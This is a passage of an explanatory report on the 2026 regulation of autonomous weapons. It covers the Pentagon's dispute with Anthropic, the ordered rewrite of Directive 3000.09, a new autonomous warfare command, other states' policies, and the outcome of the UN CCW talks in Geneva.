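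On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it, and move away from its products within six months. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service describes this denial as undoing the injunction, but its account ends on 21 April, before any final ruling.

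The dispute was more about who sets the limits than about any particular weapon. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would already require rigorous testing and, in most cases, senior review before it did. Officials were reportedly concerned that Anthropic might try to limit the military's use of its models. Commanders have reason to worry about relying on software whose maker could object in the middle of a war, but the maker may also know better than its customers how the software fails. Even if Anthropic had won, its terms would have covered only its own models, so they could not have replaced a public rule.

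### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It instructs national security agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on. It also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires an annual review of the directive after that.

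The memorandum does not specify what the update should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the Pentagon could decide that a second round of senior approval is one of them. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would rule out an AI-guided drone that hunts for targets without a radio link, which the 2023 directive allows after review. Under a looser reading, correcting the software between missions would be enough.

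A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent such incidents and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also warned that an enemy could trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS spoke to him later that month.

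Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. That is plausible for weapons that might hit the soldiers using them, but soldiers have less of a personal stake in errors that endanger only distant civilians. Horowitz also saw an opportunity for Congress to put into law the central role of humans in decisions about force.

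As NOTUS describes it, the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. The Pentagon could not then drop these requirements by rewriting its own policy. But the draft would put the directive's vague phrase into law without explaining what human judgement involves. The provisions will become law only if the compromise bill released on 8 December includes them and is enacted.

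As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the revised directive due three months earlier. It may have missed the deadline or kept the new text private. By law, it must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain why, so they may know more than the public. For now, the 2023 version is the best available guide to American policy.

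### A new command for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around these weapons while the rules are under revision. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth announced the command in a speech on 30 September. It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to an internal memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should be able to begin operating by 1 October.

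A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. Much of the work could then start anyway, but with a weaker legal basis and less say for Congress.

The new command may complicate how the directive divides responsibilities. Under the 2023 version, weapons developers, such as the armed services and Special Operations Command, must test weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders must use them only as approved. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it could both develop and use weapons. The revised directive would then need to make clear that the command has both sets of duties. Otherwise, it might be unclear who has to submit a drone for review if the command buys it, changes its software and sends it into battle.

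### Should the rules cover targeting software?

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so a program that recommends targets to a headquarters probably falls outside it. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to function. It is unclear whether that includes a program that serves hundreds of different weapons. CSIS wants to extend the term to targeting software. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, prefers a narrower update to the existing definitions.

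The war in Iran shows why the wider definition is attractive. Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, according to NOTUS. Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. This does not show that an AI model chose the school, because old data could also have misled human planners. But a bad label can lead to an attack on the wrong target even if a person selects the target and the weapon works perfectly.

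The wider definition might change less than its supporters hope. Targeting software that leaves the choice to people would count as semi-autonomous, so it would still be exempt from senior review. But it would have to meet the directive's requirements for testing, clear screens and operator training, which are useful safeguards against automation bias. It would be difficult to decide which software the definition should cover, since maps, weather forecasts and intelligence databases all contribute to attacks.

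A narrower update could help with weapons that are hard to classify, such as the drone swarm in Just Security's example, which reaches a tank formation after the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify how long an operator's choice of a target group remains valid. Limiting how much time may pass after that choice, or how far the targets may move, would make it easier to tell when the swarm has started selecting targets itself.

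The two proposals deal with different problems, so the Pentagon could adopt both. The Senate's draft, a third approach, would require human judgement in planning attacks, so it could cover targeting software without classifying it as a weapon.

### Britain, France and China

British policy could also permit autonomous weapons. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. The second option resembles the American idea of judgement before launch, so both countries might accept a drone that hunts tanks within a small area without human supervision. The British policy sets no fixed minimum for "context-appropriate" involvement, just as the American directive sets none for "appropriate" judgement.

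France has declared that it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it uses the term narrowly. In 2021, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces ministry, applied it to weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any assessment of the situation by commanders. The committee accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, which may identify and attack targets within limits that commanders set. By this definition, a drone that needs no human check after launch could still be partially autonomous.

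China explained its position in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks in Geneva, not in published rules for its own forces. It described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, very few would qualify. For example, a loitering munition that searches for tanks, never learns and switches itself off after 40 minutes would not. The paper also described "acceptable" weapons, which can be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time. Without a radio link, the same munition would not be acceptable either, so the paper leaves its status unclear.

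## What have states agreed internationally?

A national policy binds only the country that wrote it, so states have been discussing common rules at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. By December 2026 they had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a non-binding list of safeguards and a plan to write an international instrument by 2028. They had not decided whether that instrument would be a treaty, and no treaty yet covers autonomous weapons as a class.

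### A convention in which one state can block the rest

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that join it. The laser protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site.

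The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. This keeps the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks, and they are among the states most likely to build autonomous weapons. But it also limits new rules to those that every party will accept.

After informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, affirming that the laws of war apply fully to such weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring them. The principles don't forbid any weapon or require any particular level of human control.

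In 2023 the parties asked the experts for a set of "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive drafts known as the rolling text. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

### Which weapons does the text cover?

The experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines this wording in detail.

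The experts' description depends on what a weapon can do. A United Nations transcript records In den Bosch saying that the weapon's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant. Directive 3000.09 instead depends on how a weapon is meant to work, so the experts' wording leaves a manufacturer less room to dismiss a drone's switch to a new target as a malfunction.

The description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out determine both the specific target and the moment of engagement. It therefore doesn't cover an attack in which an FPV pilot clicks on a tank and lets the drone finish its dive. The exception also applies when people choose a specific group, such as one formation they have identified, but not when they choose a category, such as "tanks", and the weapon picks targets from it.

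One delegation objected to including the moment of engagement. According to another United Nations transcript, it argued that the essential question is who determines the target. If a crew approves an attack on one tank and the drone circles until a civilian car has driven away, the exception might not apply because the drone chose the moment, even though waiting made the attack safer.

The description clearly covers full autonomy (level 4). It also covers human veto (level 3), because the weapon can attack if the operator does nothing. Remote control (level 1) and human approval (level 2) normally fall under the exception. A drone like the Altius is harder to place, because it can carry out a whole attack by itself but its users reportedly require an operator's approval.

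Networked weapons are also hard to define. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, whereas the adopted version covers components "operating together". In den Bosch said the meaning was essentially the same, but Sari doubts it. A radar, an analysis program and a missile launcher might work together for one attack and separately for the next, so nobody could fully determine in advance what belongs to the weapon. States might then have to legally review sensors and software that are not themselves weapons.

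That reading could bring some targeting software into the talks, but only where it works with an autonomous weapon. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the agenda "very narrow" because it leaves out much of the AI already used on the battlefield, especially to generate targets.

### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

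Many states favour a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate all others. The ICRC proposes the same structure but would also ban every autonomous weapon that targets people.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, has both tiers. Its first tier prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or can't otherwise comply with the laws of war. Such weapons are already unlawful, so this adds little. The second tier consists mostly of measures that states "should" take. The September 2026 report kept some of them and weakened or dropped others:

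| December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | Reference levels affected |
|---|---|---|
| No use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | No ban on unpredictable weapons, according to the ICRC | 3 and 4 |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | 3 and 4, without requiring level 2 |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Kept | Mainly 4, where they substitute for supervision |
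| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Ability to stop or neutralise the weapon, where feasible | 3 through an operator's command, 4 through a timer |
| No significant change by the machine to its mission parameters without a human | A gap, according to France | Mainly 4 |
| Measures against automation bias | Kept | Mainly 3 |

Neither version requires a human to approve each attack. The loitering munition described earlier, which searches for tanks alone once its link is jammed, is limited in area, duration and type of target. If a timer disarms it after 40 minutes, it could also satisfy the December draft's clause on deactivation, although nobody could stop it during the search. Like Directive 3000.09, the draft sets no maximum for any of these limits.

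Under the December draft, states would also restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out attacks on people, but the draft contains no explicit ban on them, and the ICRC still lists such a ban as unresolved.

The clause on automation bias does not cover most operators who approve a machine's proposals, because the experts' description excludes most weapons that need approval. When a weapon is fully autonomous, it has no operator during the attack who could be biased.

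Delegates also disagreed about the evidence a state needs before it relies on such a weapon. One delegate, quoted in a United Nations transcript, asked the group to restore the word "realistic" to a clause on simulations. The same delegate wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, but acknowledged that the technical meanings of both words complicate the drafting. After the report was adopted, France still listed the technical features of tests among the subjects that need more work.

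States judged the result very differently. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the American delegate praised the description and the paragraphs on human judgement as major advances. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also found the report weaker than the discussions behind it, but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

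Turkey joined the consensus only after recording that the elements create no new legal obligations and don't require constant, direct human control. Its statement shows how little the text would change for a state that already claims to follow the laws of war.

### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. The main proposals differed in ambition and speed, as this comparison from Nihon Jiji Shimbun shows:

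| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is open | 2028 | 10 a year |

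According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority supported the third proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and during the night it became a protocol and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

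At about two on Saturday morning, the mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

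Supporters of a treaty had already lost more important things before they lost the word "negotiate", which has attracted most of the attention. The two o'clock version no longer contained a promise of a protocol, and any state could have blocked the outcome of negotiations, just as it can block the outcome of "elaboration". The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the experts now have no agreed instruction to include a ban on anything.

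The conference's final document gives them a more advanced task than before, which is to write the instrument itself. They must set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws, and consider whether the law needs further development. They must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They have 20 meeting days over two years, fewer than the 30 they needed for the elements alone. The first session is due to start on 1 March 2027.

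The parties also endorsed the September elements, but they could not agree on the conference's agenda or rules of procedure. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC was disappointed. Both reactions are understandable, since the experts have moved from listing elements to drafting text but don't yet know whether that text will become law.

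### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that humans must control such weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm attacks cause.

The United States argued in a working paper before the conference that a non-binding document is easier to revise as technology and tactics change, and that states can apply it at once instead of waiting for enough of them to ratify a treaty. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians when armed forces use it properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

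India worries about stigmatising the technology and hindering legitimate research, and wants the talks to take account of states' different security situations. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not call for a treaty. Japan stresses the participation of the major military powers, and told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones.

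Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the existing laws of war to govern human decisions. Austria fears that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. For example, one government could let a drone search a suburb for ten minutes and another for six hours, and both could claim to have taken feasible precautions.

This is a strong reason for more specific rules, but not necessarily for a treaty, because a voluntary document could also contain a time limit. A treaty adds an obligation that a government can't abandon simply by rewriting its own policy, as the Pentagon can with Directive 3000.09. But making the September elements binding would achieve little by itself. They contain no numerical limits and no ban on targeting people, so states would be legally committed to standards that they could still interpret as they liked.

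Some states are open to a mixture of legal and political commitments. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines the two. France said the new mandate could be for negotiations, but was ready to work on a mandate that all states could accept.

### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the convention

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block its resolutions. The resolutions don't bind states, but they show where governments stand. In 2025 the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee went further and urged them to move to negotiations on an instrument, by 163 votes to 5 with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

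Campaigners counted only 98 states in support of a treaty in November, perhaps partly because a state can vote for negotiations without supporting a treaty. Fewer still had committed to a particular text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text in September 2025 and over 70 a year later.

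States have left blocked talks before. Campaigners and sympathetic governments secured bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by negotiating outside the CCW. In 2013, after three states blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote. Panama has suggested another route, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties convene a conference on a new protocol. A single state could not then block the start of negotiations, though it might still be able to block the adoption of a protocol.

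Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them in another forum. These states may struggle to persuade enough others to join them. At the September meeting, Russia called other forums counterproductive, while India and South Korea warned against fragmented rules. South Africa also opposed moving the talks, even though it wanted a mandate to negotiate. These statements came before the November conference, so some governments may have changed their minds, but others may prefer to wait for the experts' report in 2028.

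The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on mines or cluster munitions, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons written without them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, so even committed members may leave when they feel less safe. A treaty among willing states would therefore be unlikely to stop a drone like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia. It could still stop its members from making, buying or transferring the weapons it banned, and might make it harder for American forces to keep such weapons at bases on members' territory.
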